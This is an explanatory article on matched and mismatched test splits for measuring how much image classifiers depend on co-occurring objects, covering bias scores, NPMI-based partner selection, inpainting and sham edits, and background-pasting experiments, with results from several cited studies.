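# Matched and mismatched test splits for measuring whether image classifiers depend on co-occurring objects

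## What is a matched and mismatched pair of test splits?

An image classifier is a program that attaches one or more labels to a picture, such as "toaster" or "kitchen". Developers train it on photographs that people have labelled, adjusting the program until its answers agree with the human labels. These labels usually indicate that a picture contains a toaster, but not where it is. Since toasters are mostly found in kitchens, near microwaves and kettles, a classifier can label many toaster pictures correctly by responding partly to the microwave.

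Matched and mismatched test splits measure how much an image classifier depends on the objects that usually appear with the one it is identifying. For a toaster, the matched split contains images of toasters with the objects that usually surround them. In the mismatched split, those objects are missing or replaced by something else. Researchers score the classifier on both splits and treat the difference, called the gap, as a sign of dependence on the surrounding objects.

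Suppose we photograph a toaster three times, first on a kitchen counter beside a microwave, then on the same counter without the microwave, and finally beside a bicycle. A classifier that recognizes the toaster only in the first photograph has probably been relying on the microwave. Three photographs prove little, because the lighting or angle may also have changed, so researchers collect many images of each kind and compare averages.

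### Why an ordinary test set misses the problem

Developers normally split one collection of photographs at random into a training set and a test set. Toasters appear with microwaves equally often in both sets, so a classifier that relies on the microwave to recognize a toaster does well on both. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason cues from co-occurring objects go unnoticed on standard benchmarks.

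A little arithmetic shows how well the problem can hide. Let *p* be the share of target images in which the usual companion is present. If the score is the share of target images that the classifier gets right, then

overall score = *p* × (score with the companion) + (1 − *p*) × (score without it).

When *p* is close to 1, the second term is nearly zero. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, counted 2,209 images in the COCO-Stuff dataset that show skis with a person and only 29 that show skis without one, so *p* is about 0.987. On a test set with these proportions, a classifier that finds 80 percent of skis whether or not a person is present would score 80 percent. A classifier that finds 81 percent of skis with a person and none without would score within a tenth of a point of that. Distinguishing the two requires reporting results on the 29 rare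 images separately or adding more images like them.

### The parts of the picture

The *target* is the object or scene category that the classifier must name, here the toaster. A *co-occurring object* is another object that often appears in images of the target, such as the microwave. *Scene layout* is the spatial arrangement of surfaces and spaces (walls, floor, horizon, depth, openness), regardless of which movable objects are present. A *contextual cue* is any feature outside the target that helps predict the label.

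The word *background* is imprecise because it covers everything in the image outside the target object. In a photo of a toaster, that includes the microwave, the kettle, the tiled wall and the depth of the counter. An experimenter who cuts out the toaster and pastes it into a meadow removes both the co-occurring objects and the layout, so if the classifier's score drops, nobody can tell which of the two mattered. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, acknowledge that context also includes scene type and lighting, and deliberately restrict their analysis to co-occurring objects.

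A *shortcut* is a decision rule that works on the training distribution (the population of pictures from which the training set comes) but fails where the intended rule would still work. This definition follows *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which applies the term to rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. "If there is a microwave, answer toaster" is a shortcut. A classifier that gives the microwave some weight and still recognizes a toaster when no microwave is present uses context but does not follow this rule.

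Company is also only one form of context. Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, listed five relations between an object and its setting. An object normally rests on something, hides what is behind it, belongs in that kind of scene, occupies a plausible position there and has a familiar size relative to its neighbours. Galleguillos and Belongie built a shorter taxonomy on that list in 2010, which Tomaszewska and Biecek (2024), in *Position*, take over and extend:

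- Semantic context is the help that comes from objects being present together, wherever they stand. The microwave beside the toaster belongs here.
- Spatial context is the help that comes from how things are placed. Someone wearing a stethoscope is probably a physician, and someone whom only the end of it touches is probably a patient.
- Scale context is the help that comes from a neighbour of known size. Without one, a silver hoop could be a ring or a bracelet.

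Splits built around co-occurring objects are meant to test the effect of semantic context, but they can easily disturb the other two. A toaster beside a bicycle may well be on a garage floor, which is an odd place for a toaster even without the bicycle. This matters at least for people, since in experiments by Biederman and colleagues, a fire hydrant in a kitchen caused no more interference than one on top of a mailbox in a street.

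### Three kinds of mismatch

With *S* for whatever score the researchers choose, such as average precision (a measure of how well the classifier ranks images with the target above images without it), the gap is

gap = *S*(matched) − *S*(mismatched).

A positive gap means that the classifier does worse on the mismatched images. The formula is simple, and most of the difficulty is in defining "mismatched", which covers at least three different situations.

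The cue can be absent, as on the counter without the microwave, or another object can replace it. The replacement can be neutral, making no label more likely than another, or it can point to a different label. Whether the bicycle is neutral depends on the classifier's labels and training photographs as well as the test photograph. It is neutral if bicycles accompany no label in particular. If "bicycle helmet" is a label, and helmets in the training photographs usually come with bicycles, the same photograph contains a cue for the wrong answer. If "bicycle" is also a label and the classifier may give only one label per picture, answering "bicycle" is not clearly a mistake.

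Gairola and colleagues replace the cue with another object. Their typical and atypical splits both show the target with at least one partner object. For a toaster, a microwave is a typical partner and a car is an atypical one. Toasters and giraffes never appear together in their training photographs, so they use generated images for such pairs. Because an atypical partner rarely appears with the target, it may count as evidence against the target, so the gap between the two splits should not be treated as the effect of simply removing the microwave.

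Their own generated images suggest how much the effect of removing a target's usual partners can differ from that of replacing them. They tested DINOv3, an image model pretrained without labels, after fine-tuning it to name objects. They measured F1, which penalizes both missed objects and falsely named ones. The model scored 88.6 with four typical partners beside the target and 48.0 with four atypical ones, a gap of 40.6 points. When the target stood alone, the model scored 91.3 in typical surroundings and 92.0 in atypical ones, so the gap was slightly negative. The comparison is imperfect because the model has more to name in a scene with five objects than in a scene with one. Still, interpreting a classifier's context gap requires knowing whether the usual partners were removed or replaced, and with what.

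### Pictures without the target

So far every picture has contained a toaster, so we haven't tested for false positives. A classifier that relies on the microwave should also predict a toaster in pictures that have a microwave but no toaster. Pictures fall into four cells, depending on whether they contain the target and whether they contain its context.

| | Microwave present | Microwave absent |
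|---|---|---|
| **Toaster present** | Matched. A miss is an ordinary recognition failure. | Mismatched. Extra misses suggest that the classifier needed the microwave. |
| **Toaster absent** | Mismatched. Extra false alarms suggest that the microwave triggered the answer "toaster". | Matched. A false alarm has some other cause. |

The evidence of dependence is the extra errors in one cell compared with a neighbouring cell. A single error isn't enough, because classifiers miss some toasters even under the best conditions.

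Shetty and colleagues name the two mismatched cells "object-without-context" and "context-without-object". In their example, a classifier can miss a keyboard on a desk without a monitor, and hallucinate a keyboard when there is only a monitor. Singh and colleagues describe the same pair of errors in a kitchen, where a classifier may miss a microwave when there is no refrigerator nearby, or detect a refrigerator when there is only a microwave. They also note that this dependence has a direction. The label "ski" may depend on the person while the label "person" does not depend on the skis, so testing how a classifier recognizes toasters reveals little about how it recognizes microwaves.

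A classifier that answers "toaster" to every picture finds all the toasters, whether they are beside microwaves or bicycles, so its gap in the top row is zero. Its errors appear only in the bottom row, which is why the test needs both rows. The pure microwave rule, by contrast, is right on every image in both matched cells and wrong on every image in both mismatched cells.

One can also compare the two mismatched cells directly. A good toaster classifier should give a higher toaster score to a picture with a companion object removed than to a picture with the toaster removed. Shetty and colleagues made such pictures by erasing one object at a time from real photographs, and checked whether a classifier of 80 object categories scored them in this order. On average over the categories, for 34 percent of images, the version without the target object scored higher than at least one version that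 still contained it. The classifier dates from 2018, and the percentage is only of historical interest, but the check works for any classifier that outputs a score.

### When the label is a scene

When the classifier has to recognize a kitchen, the target fills the whole picture, so no object lies outside it as the microwave lies outside the toaster. The objects are also partly what makes the room a kitchen. Tomaszewska and Biecek imagine a room that is empty except for one chair, which could be a doctor's room, a classroom or a stage. If a blackboard is added, the room is most probably a classroom, so it is reasonable for a classifier to change its answer.

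This spoils the simplest mismatch, the absent cue. Take the microwave out of a kitchen and it remains a kitchen. Take out the stove, the sink and the counter as well, and the label itself has become doubtful. A classifier that stops answering "kitchen" at that point has a lower score against the old label and may nevertheless be right. So whoever builds the splits has to decide beforehand which objects are incidental to a kitchen and which help to define it, and reasonable people will draw that line in different places. (Is an office pantry with a sink and a microwave a kitchen?)

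Replacing an incidental object with one that doesn't belong in the scene seems a cleaner test. A kitchen with a bicycle in place of the microwave is clearly still a kitchen, so if the classifier now labels it "garage", that label is hard to defend. The bottom row of the table needs the same care, since a "non-kitchen" with enough kitchen objects in it becomes a kitchen.

### People use context too

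Whether a particular use of context is acceptable depends on what the classifier is for. People use context all the time, mostly to their advantage. *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects* (Markov and Võ, 2025) describes context as a way of filling perceptual gaps.

Biederman and colleagues gave 96 students the name of an object, showed them a drawn scene for 150 milliseconds, and then marked one location with a dot. The students had to say whether the named object had been there. They missed 24.9 percent of objects in normal relations to their setting, and 45.0 percent of objects that violated at least one of the five relations. They were also more likely to wrongly report an absent object that would have fitted the scene, such as a frying pan in a kitchen, than one that would not, such as a truck. An oddly placed object did not make its normally placed neighbours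 any harder to detect.

Biederman and colleagues had averaged the false-alarm rates (the bottom row of the four-cell table) over likely and unlikely objects, which inflates the apparent advantage of a fitting scene. When Hollingworth and Henderson repeated the experiment in 1998 and kept the two rates separate, the advantage disappeared. According to *The role of contextual materials in object recognition*, criticism of this averaging is why researchers have since turned to tasks in which people name what they saw, with no object suggested to them.

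*Context in Object and Scene Perception* (Davenport, 2005) reports a set of such experiments, which Davenport had published with Mary Potter in 2004. Participants saw each photograph for 80 milliseconds and typed the name of either the foreground object or the setting. The mismatched photographs came from swapping objects between scenes, for instance putting a zebra in a living room and a sofa on the African plains.

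| Share named correctly | Fitting partner | Unfitting partner | No partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreground object | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Setting | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Objects were named 14 points more accurately in a fitting setting than in an unfitting one, and settings were named 16 points more accurately with a fitting foreground object than with an unfitting one. Compared with being shown alone, objects were named 9 points less accurately in a fitting setting, while settings were named 2 points more accurately with a fitting object, a difference that is not statistically significant. Davenport suggests that a lone object on white benefits from its clear outline, so the 9-point drop is weak evidence that context harms recognition. The settings could also include objects of their own, such as a fireplace in a living room, so the results don't separate the effect of layout from that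 of accompanying objects. *The influence of scene context on object recognition* replicated the effect on object naming and found it again with a more controlled set of pictures. That set minimized differences in how closely objects matched fitting and unfitting settings in low-level visual features and shapes, which makes an explanation by visual similarity less likely.

However, people seem to need the context less than some classifiers do. Gairola and colleagues asked human raters to list everything they could identify in generated scenes, presumably with more than 80 milliseconds to look. The raters named the target in 98.3 percent of scenes where it appeared alone and in 97.3 percent of scenes where it appeared with objects that never accompany it in the training photographs. For the fine-tuned DINOv3 model, the share fell from 98.0 to 67.0 percent.

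## How are the two splits sorted out of existing photographs?

Sorting real photographs into matched and mismatched splits requires labels for the companions as well as for the target. Researchers often use COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have marked 80 categories of objects, including toasters and microwaves. Its labels make it easy to separate the toaster photographs that contain a microwave from the ones that don't. COCO-Stuff adds labels for 91 kinds of surface and material, such as road and ceiling.

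Deciding which co-occurring objects to sort by is harder. A toaster may appear with a microwave, a sink, a person and a bowl of fruit, and each would give a different pair of splits. Singh and colleagues pick the object whose absence most reduces a trained classifier's confidence in the target. Gairola and colleagues pick objects by counting labels, so they don't need a classifier at this stage.

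### Choosing companions by a classifier's confidence

For COCO-Stuff, Singh and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They train an ordinary classifier on 80 percent of the training images and hold back the other 20 percent.
2. For each target *b*, they list the categories that appear in at least 20 percent of the images of *b*.
3. For each category *z* on that list, they compute a bias score on the held-back images.
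4. They keep the category with the highest score as the context *c* of that target.
5. They rank the resulting pairs and keep the 20 with the highest scores.

The bias score is a ratio of two averages, both taken over images that contain the target:

bias(*b*, *z*) = (mean predicted probability of *b* when *z* is present) / (mean predicted probability of *b* when *z* is absent).

If the classifier gives toasters an average probability of 0.6 beside a microwave and 0.2 without one, the score is 3. A score of 1 means the microwave makes no difference. The 20 percent floor in step 2 (10 percent for a dataset of clothing photographs) excludes rare companion objects, because their ratios could be based on only a few predictions.

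Each of the 20 pairs then gets two test distributions. The "co-occur" distribution is the matched split and contains the images with both *b* and *c*. The "exclusive" distribution is the mismatched split and contains the images with *b* but without *c*. The name "exclusive" is slightly misleading, because *c* is the only cue that has to be missing. For example, a photograph of skis leaning against a snowy hut counts as exclusive if nobody is in it, even though the snow strongly hints at skis.

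Both distributions also include every test image without *b*, because average precision is meaningless when every image contains the target. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report this detail in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, for which they rebuilt the experiment from scratch. For skis and people, they counted 984 test images with both, 9 with skis and no person, and 39,511 without skis. The exclusive score for skis therefore depends on how well the classifier ranks 9 images above 39,511 others. Many of the others presumably show people, and a classifier that treats a person as evidence of skis will rank some of those above images of skis without a person.

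Kim and colleagues also corrected the training count for this pair. Singh and colleagues had reported 2,209 images of skis with a person, but they confirmed that this is the total number of ski images, of which 2,180 show a person.

Across the 20 pairs, the standard classifier of Singh and colleagues had a mean average precision (mAP) of 66.2 on the co-occur distributions and 24.5 on the exclusive ones, a gap of 41.7 points. The classifier was a ResNet-50, a common network at the time, so these numbers are mainly of historical interest. They also come from worst cases, because Singh and colleagues chose pairs that showed a large drop in a classifier's confidence. Average precision also tends to fall as images of the target become rarer, so some gap would remain even for a classifier that ignored any people in the image.

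The average conceals large differences between pairs:

| Target and context | Bias score | Co-occur AP | Exclusive AP | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skis, person | 2.28 | 91.5 | 2.8 | 88.7 |
| Baseball glove, person | 339.15 | 91.0 | 12.3 | 78.7 |
| Skateboard, person | 7.36 | 91.3 | 14.8 | 76.5 |
| Tennis racket, person | 4.15 | 97.6 | 53.5 | 44.1 |
| Microwave, oven | 2.08 | 60.9 | 35.3 | 25.6 |
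| Toaster, ceiling | 3.70 | 5.0 | 7.6 | −2.6 |

The bias score poorly predicts the size of the gap. Skis have a much lower score than baseball gloves but a larger gap. A ratio grows without limit as its denominator approaches zero, so the score of 339 for baseball gloves mostly reflects the almost-zero probability the classifier gave them in images without people. Average precision, by contrast, depends only on how the classifier ranks the images.

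The classifier hardly recognizes toasters, with an average precision of 5.0 even under supposedly favourable conditions. That score can't fall much when the ceiling is out of view, so the reversed gap for toasters doesn't show that the classifier recognizes them independently of context.

A ceiling is also part of the room's layout rather than a co-occurring object in the sense used here. The same is true of the road for cars and buses, which are also on the list. The mean of 24.5 therefore mixes missing objects with missing surfaces. It also largely reflects things that people wear, hold or ride, because nine of the 20 contexts are "person".

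### Does another classifier select the same pairs?

The bias score is computed from one classifier's probabilities, so a different classifier may produce a different list of targets. Kim and colleagues tested this by training their own classifier to the published recipe and repeating the selection. Of their 20 targets, 18 matched the originals on COCO-Stuff, and 18 matched on Animals with Attributes, where the labels are properties of animals such as "spots". Only 10 matched on DeepFashion, where the labels are properties of clothes such as "striped".

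The classifier may not explain all of the disagreement on DeepFashion. The original authors told Kim and colleagues that they had cleaned the DeepFashion pairs by hand, which the published description omits. Someone following that description would therefore get a somewhat different list even with an identical classifier.

Even a small change in the list can matter. On the original COCO-Stuff pairs, the classifier of Kim and colleagues scored 65.0 and 23.9, close to the published result. On the pairs it had selected itself, it scored 63.7 and 20.6, so the gap grew from 41.1 to 43.1 points. On DeepFashion, the gap shrank from 13.6 to 10.0 points when they switched to their own pairs. (The measure there was top-3 recall, which counts how often a correct label is among the classifier's three highest guesses.)

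Kim and colleagues used the original pairs for all their later comparisons. If each new classifier were tested on pairs selected using that classifier, a smaller gap could come from either a better classifier or an easier list. The original list still reflects the weaknesses of the classifier that first produced it.

### Choosing companions by counting labels

Gairola and colleagues avoid the dependence on a classifier by using normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI). It measures how much more or less often two categories appear in the same image than they would by chance:

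NPMI(*a*, *b*) = log[ *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) × *p*(*b*)) ] / −log *p*(*a*, *b*).

Here *p*(*a*) is the share of images that contain *a*, and *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share that contain both. If the two categories were independent, *p*(*a*, *b*) would equal *p*(*a*) × *p*(*b*), and the score would be 0. The score is 1 if neither category ever appears without the other, and it approaches −1 as *p*(*a*, *b*) approaches 0. The base of the logarithm cancels out.

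Suppose we have 1,000 images, of which 20 show toasters, 50 show microwaves and 10 show both. We would expect 0.02 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 1 image with both by chance, so the pair is ten times as common as expected. With logarithms to base 10, the numerator of NPMI is log 10 = 1 and the denominator is −log 0.01 = 2, so NPMI is 0.5.

Now suppose 300 of the images show cars and only one of these also shows a toaster. If cars and toasters appeared independently, we would expect 6 images to show both, so the numerator is log(1/6), or about −0.78. The denominator is −log 0.001 = 3, and NPMI is about −0.26.

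| Companion of the toaster | Images with the companion | Joint images | Joint images expected by chance | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 50 | 10 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Person | 600 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Car | 300 | 1 | 6 | −0.26 |

The row for people shows why raw counts are misleading. More toasters appear with a person than with a microwave, but only because most of the photographs include people.

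This correction can give a pair a low score even when one object always appears with the other. Suppose another 20 images show skis, and every one of them also shows a person. The NPMI of skis and people is only 0.13, because most people in the collection are not skiing. Toasters and microwaves score 0.5, although half of the toasters have no microwave nearby. NPMI is also symmetric, so unlike the bias score, it cannot show that skis depend on people more than people depend on skis.

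### From NPMI to two sets of images

Gairola and colleagues compute NPMI for all pairs of the 80 COCO categories from 117,266 training images. They then sort the 5,000 images of COCO's validation set, which the models did not train on. For each target, which they call the "anchor", the procedure is:

1. List the possible partners. A candidate for the typical side must share at least five training images with the target. A candidate for the atypical side must share at least one training image and one validation image.
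2. Take the top fifth of the typical candidates by NPMI as typical partners, and the bottom fifth of the atypical candidates as atypical partners.
3. Put an image of the target in the typical split if it contains at least one typical partner and no atypical partner. The atypical split follows the reverse rule.
4. Discard some typical images at random until the target has about as many of them as atypical ones.

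The minimum counts in step 1 matter most for rare categories. If two categories each appear in five of 1,000 images, and appear together in only one, their NPMI is 0.53. That single photograph is enough to give them a higher score than toasters and microwaves.

Each target has its own cut-offs in step 2 because a fixed number of partners would be too few for a category with many strong partners and too many for one with hardly any. Separate cut-offs also restore some of the direction that NPMI lacks, since a microwave can be among the toaster's top partners without the toaster being among the microwave's. A person can also still be a typical partner despite a modest score, as in Gairola and colleagues' skateboard example.

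But "typical" is a relative term here. Of the 850 typical partner entries across all targets, 54 have an NPMI of zero or less, meaning the partner appears with the target no more often than chance predicts. The average NPMI is still clearly higher for typical partners (+0.21) than for atypical ones (−0.23).

The rule in step 3 excludes photographs that show the target object with both common and rare companions. For example, a photograph of a toaster beside a microwave, with a car visible through the window, goes into neither split. The rule also excludes photographs of a toaster alone, or only with objects that are neither common nor rare companions, whereas the exclusive distribution of Singh and colleagues can include them.

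Before step 4, the typical side had 3,501 images and the atypical side had 389. Step 4 reduced the typical side to 465. Sixteen of the 80 targets dropped out because they had no atypical images, and 28 of the remaining 64 had fewer than three. An average over targets can therefore depend heavily on a few photographs.

### How much does the cut-off matter?

The definition of NPMI doesn't require a cut at one fifth. A stricter cut sharpens the contrast between partners but leaves fewer images. In an appendix, Gairola and colleagues compare five cuts using several versions of Co-DINO, a detector that names each object and draws a box around it. The last column below gives the gap in average precision for the version with standard training.

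| Share of partners taken from each end | Mean NPMI, typical / atypical | Images, typical / atypical | Targets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.09 / −0.15 | 491 / 419 | 56 | 9.2 |
| 40% | +0.12 / −0.17 | 614 / 536 | 63 | 5.1 |
| 30% | +0.16 / −0.20 | 554 / 490 | 63 | 3.9 |
| 20% | +0.21 / −0.23 | 465 / 389 | 64 | 9.2 |
| 10% | +0.29 / −0.26 | 300 / 259 | 61 | 4.9 |

They prefer the 20 percent cut because it keeps the most targets, separates the partners clearly and retains about one and a half times as many images as the 10 percent cut. These are sensible reasons, and the existence of a gap doesn't depend on the choice, since the gap is positive at every cut for all eight versions of the detector they tested.

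The size of the gap depends on the cut. If unusual co-occurring objects caused the whole gap, we would expect it to grow as those objects became more unusual. Instead it falls from 9.2 to 3.9 points, rises back to 9.2 and falls again to 4.9. Each cut admits different images and a somewhat different set of targets, and with so few photographs per target, this may be enough to move the average by several points. For all eight versions of the detector, the preferred cut also gives the largest gap or one within 0.1 points of it. Reporting only the 9.2-point gap would therefore make the effect look larger than the average over the five cuts, which is 6.5 points.

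### Whose statistics define "typical"?

These splits may be circular, because the COCO training images that determine which partners count as typical are also the images the tested models learned from. Gairola and colleagues therefore turned to Objects365, a separate collection with about 1.7 million training images, and matched its categories to COCO's 80, though eleven of the matches are only approximate. They then recomputed NPMI on Objects365 and used the new scores to sort the COCO validation images again.

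They also sorted validation images from Objects365 itself, once with each set of scores. The table gives the gaps for Co-DINO and the fine-tuned DINOv3 classifier, both trained on COCO in the standard way.

| Images tested | Source of the NPMI scores | Co-DINO gap (AP) | DINOv3 gap (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | COCO | 9.2 | 5.5 |
| COCO | Objects365 | 8.1 | 3.7 |
| Objects365 | COCO | 2.4 | 13.8 |
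| Objects365 | Objects365 | 4.6 | 7.9 |

On COCO images, the gap shrinks but doesn't disappear when the outside statistics define the splits. It shrank by 0.5 to 3.9 points across all the models and training methods that Gairola and colleagues re-tested this way. They conclude that part of the original gap reflects the statistics that define the splits.

That part need not be an error, though. A model trained on COCO had the chance to learn COCO's co-occurrences, not those of Objects365. If it relies on them, a split based on COCO's statistics should reveal more of that reliance. The DINOv3 results on Objects365 images fit this explanation, since the gap is 13.8 points with COCO's scores and 7.9 with Objects365's own.

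Co-DINO does the opposite on the same images, with a gap of 2.4 points under COCO's scores and 4.6 under those of Objects365, so the explanation is incomplete. Changing the scores also changes which photographs are in the splits. For an average target, only 44 percent of the partners that are atypical under at least one source are atypical under both, compared with 64 percent for typical partners. Some of the new photographs may be harder for one model than for the other.

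Researchers should count labels in the training set if they want to know whether a classifier has learned the co-occurrences there, and in photographs from a particular place, such as a warehouse, if they want to know how well it will handle unusual scenes in that place. A reported gap is hard to interpret without the source of the counts, since the same detector on the same collection can have a gap of 2.4 points with one source and 4.6 with another.

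### What real photographs cannot supply

Of the 3,160 possible pairs of COCO categories, 491 (15.5 percent) never appear together in the training images. In the much smaller validation set, 1,552 pairs (49.1 percent) are missing, and no choice of cut-off can produce images of them. The missing pairs are concentrated among rare categories, for which a classifier has seen the fewest examples and may most need context.

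Gairola and colleagues calculate that 85 percent of the pairs missing from the training images, such as toasters and giraffes, should have appeared together at least ten times if categories occurred independently. Rarity alone therefore doesn't explain most of these absences.

A larger collection of photographs includes more unlikely pairs, but many can still be missing. Gairola and colleagues drew up a list of unlikely pairs for their generated images, and 82.4 percent of those pairs never occur in COCO's training images. Objects365 has more than 14 times as many images, but it still lacks 36.4 percent of the pairs.

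Another option is to search for photographs of unusual combinations. UnRel, a collection of 1,071 images, came from a search for scenes such as a dog riding a bike. Singh and colleagues tested their standard classifier on it and got an mAP of 42.0. However, only three of their 20 targets appear in UnRel (cars, buses and skateboards, according to Kim and colleagues), and it has no matched images of those targets alongside the objects they usually appear with. The score of 42.0 therefore can't be compared with a matched score to measure a gap, as 24.5 can.

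Researchers can sort photographs only by the objects that have been labelled. COCO, for example, has no category for kettles. A photograph of a toaster with a kettle and a car goes into the mismatched split because the car is the only other labelled object, but the kettle may help the classifier recognise the toaster as much as a microwave would. If it does, it raises the score on the mismatched split and makes the gap between the splits too small. The same thing happens if an annotator overlooks a microwave.

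Under the method of Singh and colleagues, a photograph of a toaster beside a kettle would count as "exclusive" as long as the ceiling is out of view. COCO-Stuff's 171 categories make such oversights less likely than COCO's 80 do, but they still leave out most things people keep on a kitchen counter.

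## How can a co-occurring object be removed or swapped without changing the rest of the image?

Photographs of a toaster with and without a microwave beside it usually show different toasters in different kitchens. Researchers can avoid these differences with a *counterfactual edit*, in which they change one element of an image, keep the rest fixed, and see how the classifier's output changes. For example, they can erase the microwave, or cut out the toaster and paste it into another picture. They can also generate a new picture, which doesn't keep the rest fixed but allows combinations that nobody has photographed.

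Each technique leaves artefacts (traces of the editing), and a classifier may react to those as well as to the change in context.

| Technique | What stays the same | Typical artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing a companion | The target and most of the scene | Smeared or invented texture, leftover shadows |
| Pasting the target elsewhere | The target | Rough edges, wrong lighting or size |
| Generating a scene | Only the category of the target | Malformed, missing or extra objects |

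### Erasing an object

Shetty and colleagues erase objects from COCO photographs automatically:

1. They take the outline that annotators drew around an object, called a mask, and delete the pixels inside it.
2. An inpainting network (a program that fills holes in images) replaces them with a plausible continuation of the surroundings.
3. They run the classifier on the edited photograph and record its scores.

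They repeat this for each object in turn, including the target. The inpainting network has no connection to the classifier they test, so it can't learn to produce textures that fool the classifier.

Shetty and colleagues erase only objects that cover less than 30 percent of the image, because the results look worse when the network has to fill in most of the picture. A microwave on a counter is usually small enough, but a bed that fills half the image isn't. The limit also applies to targets, because the test needs a version of the photograph without the target. The findings therefore cover only small and medium-sized objects.

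To score a classifier, let *S*(*I* − *c*) be its score for the target *c* after *c* itself has gone from image *I*, and *S*(*I* − *d*) its score for *c* after another object *d* has gone. If the classifier relies mainly on the target, *S*(*I* − *d*) should be at least as high as *S*(*I* − *c*) for every *d*. Shetty and colleagues define two rates at which this fails:

V-min(*c*) = share of images containing *c* in which the lowest *S*(*I* − *d*) is below *S*(*I* − *c*)

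V-mean(*c*) = share of images containing *c* in which the average *S*(*I* − *d*) is below *S*(*I* − *c*)

Suppose a photograph shows a toaster, a microwave, a sink and a bowl, and a classifier gives these scores for "toaster":

| Erased object | Score for "toaster" |
|---|---|
| Microwave | 0.30 |
| Sink | 0.70 |
| Bowl | 0.80 |
| Toaster | 0.40 |

Erasing the microwave lowers the score more than erasing the toaster does, so the photograph counts towards V-min. The average of the first three scores is 0.60, which is above 0.40, so the photograph doesn't count towards V-mean.

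V-min can never be lower than V-mean, because the lowest of several scores can't exceed their average. For the 2018 classifier, V-min was the 34 percent given earlier, and V-mean was 24 percent. V-min is good at catching a strong dependence on a single companion, but a crowded photograph has more chances of producing a low score, including one caused by bad inpainting. V-mean is less sensitive to such errors, but it can hide the toaster's dependence on the microwave if removing the sink or the bowl makes no difference.

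Both rates compare one edited photograph with another, so any general harm from inpainting partly cancels out. Some harm remains because removing a microwave leaves a larger hole than removing a toaster. The mask also follows the object's outline, so a shadow on the counter or a reflection in the kettle can still be visible after the toaster is removed.

### Sham edits

Researchers often want to know how much a classifier's toaster score falls when they remove the microwave from a photograph, so they compare the edited photograph with the original. If the score falls from 0.80 to 0.50, some of that drop may come from smeared pixels where the microwave used to be.

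A sham edit estimates how much. The researcher moves the microwave's mask to an empty stretch of wall in the original photograph and inpaints that area instead. If this lowers the toaster score to 0.72, the editing accounts for about 0.08 of the drop and the missing microwave for the other 0.22. The original score drops out of the calculation:

effect of the object = *S*(sham edit) − *S*(object erased).

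The two edits need more than equal area to be comparable. Damage right beside the toaster probably matters more than damage in a far corner, and a gap in a plain wall is easier to fill convincingly than one in a cluttered counter. Averaging over several sham patches at a similar distance from the target helps control for location but does little about differences in how hard the gaps are to fill.

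*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tests object detectors on edited COCO photographs. One edit, which comes close to a sham, cuts out an object, pastes it elsewhere in the same photograph and inpaints the hole. The object still appears with the same other objects and background, so most of the drop in detection performance should come from the editing or the unusual position.

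Detectors lost little average precision on the moved objects. On a scale where 1 means no loss relative to the unedited photographs, the mean score across five detectors was 0.94, ranging from 0.89 to 1.02. Rotating an object lowered the mean much further, to 0.57. Zlotnikov and colleagues count rotation as a change of context because it alters how the object relates to the scene. But an upside-down dog also looks unusual by itself, so the low score is poor evidence of dependence on context. Shrinking an object has a similar problem because it also removes detail.

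These scores cover only the objects that were moved, rotated or shrunk. Zlotnikov and colleagues also score the detectors on all the objects in each photograph, which can give a very different result. Suppose one object in five moves and its detection rate falls by 50 points. If the other four are unaffected, the rate over all five falls by only 10 points. The score for the altered object is therefore better for measuring the direct effect of an edit, but the score for all objects is needed to find out whether the edit affects the detection of other objects, such as a toaster near a microwave that was moved.

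### Covering an object with a blank patch

Covering an object with a patch is easier than inpainting it. But the patch adds something conspicuous to the image, and classifiers don't always respond as they would if the object were absent.

In *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, Karjauv (2026) tested five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. These classifiers divide an image into a coarse grid, compute features for each cell, and average the features before choosing a label. Karjauv skipped the averaging to get a separate label for each cell, then checked whether any cell outside the target's bounding box received the target's label, first with the target visible and then with the box covered.

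| Classifier | Target visible | Target covered |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 55.3% | 24.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.5% | 28.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 55.2% | 34.7% |
| Swin | 89.2% | 35.8% |
| MaxViT | 90.3% | 37.9% |

Covering the target lowered the share for all five classifiers. We would expect this if some of the evidence in the background cells had come from the target, since each cell's features also depend on its surroundings. Swin and MaxViT, which mix information across the whole image, had the largest drops.

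For some categories, however, the convolutional networks (the older type of design in the table) assigned the target's label to background cells more often when the target was covered. Covering an object can't add context, so the patch itself may have worked as a cue, or the visible object may have led the networks to give nearby cells some other label. Either way, a score measured with a blank patch isn't the score for the background alone.

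### Pasting the target into another picture

Pasting changes everything around the target at once. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, did this with ImageNet photographs from nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect:

1. They cut out the target with GrabCut, an algorithm that separates a foreground from its surroundings.
2. They made a background from another photograph by removing the box around its object and covering the hole with tiles of the remaining background.
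3. They pasted the target onto that background.

In the Mixed-Same set, the background comes from another photograph of the same class, so a bird might appear against the sky from a different bird photograph. In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from a randomly chosen class. All the images in both sets are composites, with the same kinds of rough edges and tiled patches. Xiao and colleagues call the difference in accuracy between the two sets the background gap.

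Using Mixed-Same as the baseline greatly changes the size of the measured drop. The table shows results for two versions of ResNet-50, one trained on all of ImageNet and one trained only on ImageNet photographs of the nine classes. The last two columns give the drop to Mixed-Rand from each possible baseline.

| Training images | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Drop from original | Drop from Mixed-Same |
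|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 19.9 | 6.0 |
| Nine classes only | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 20.7 | 14.3 |

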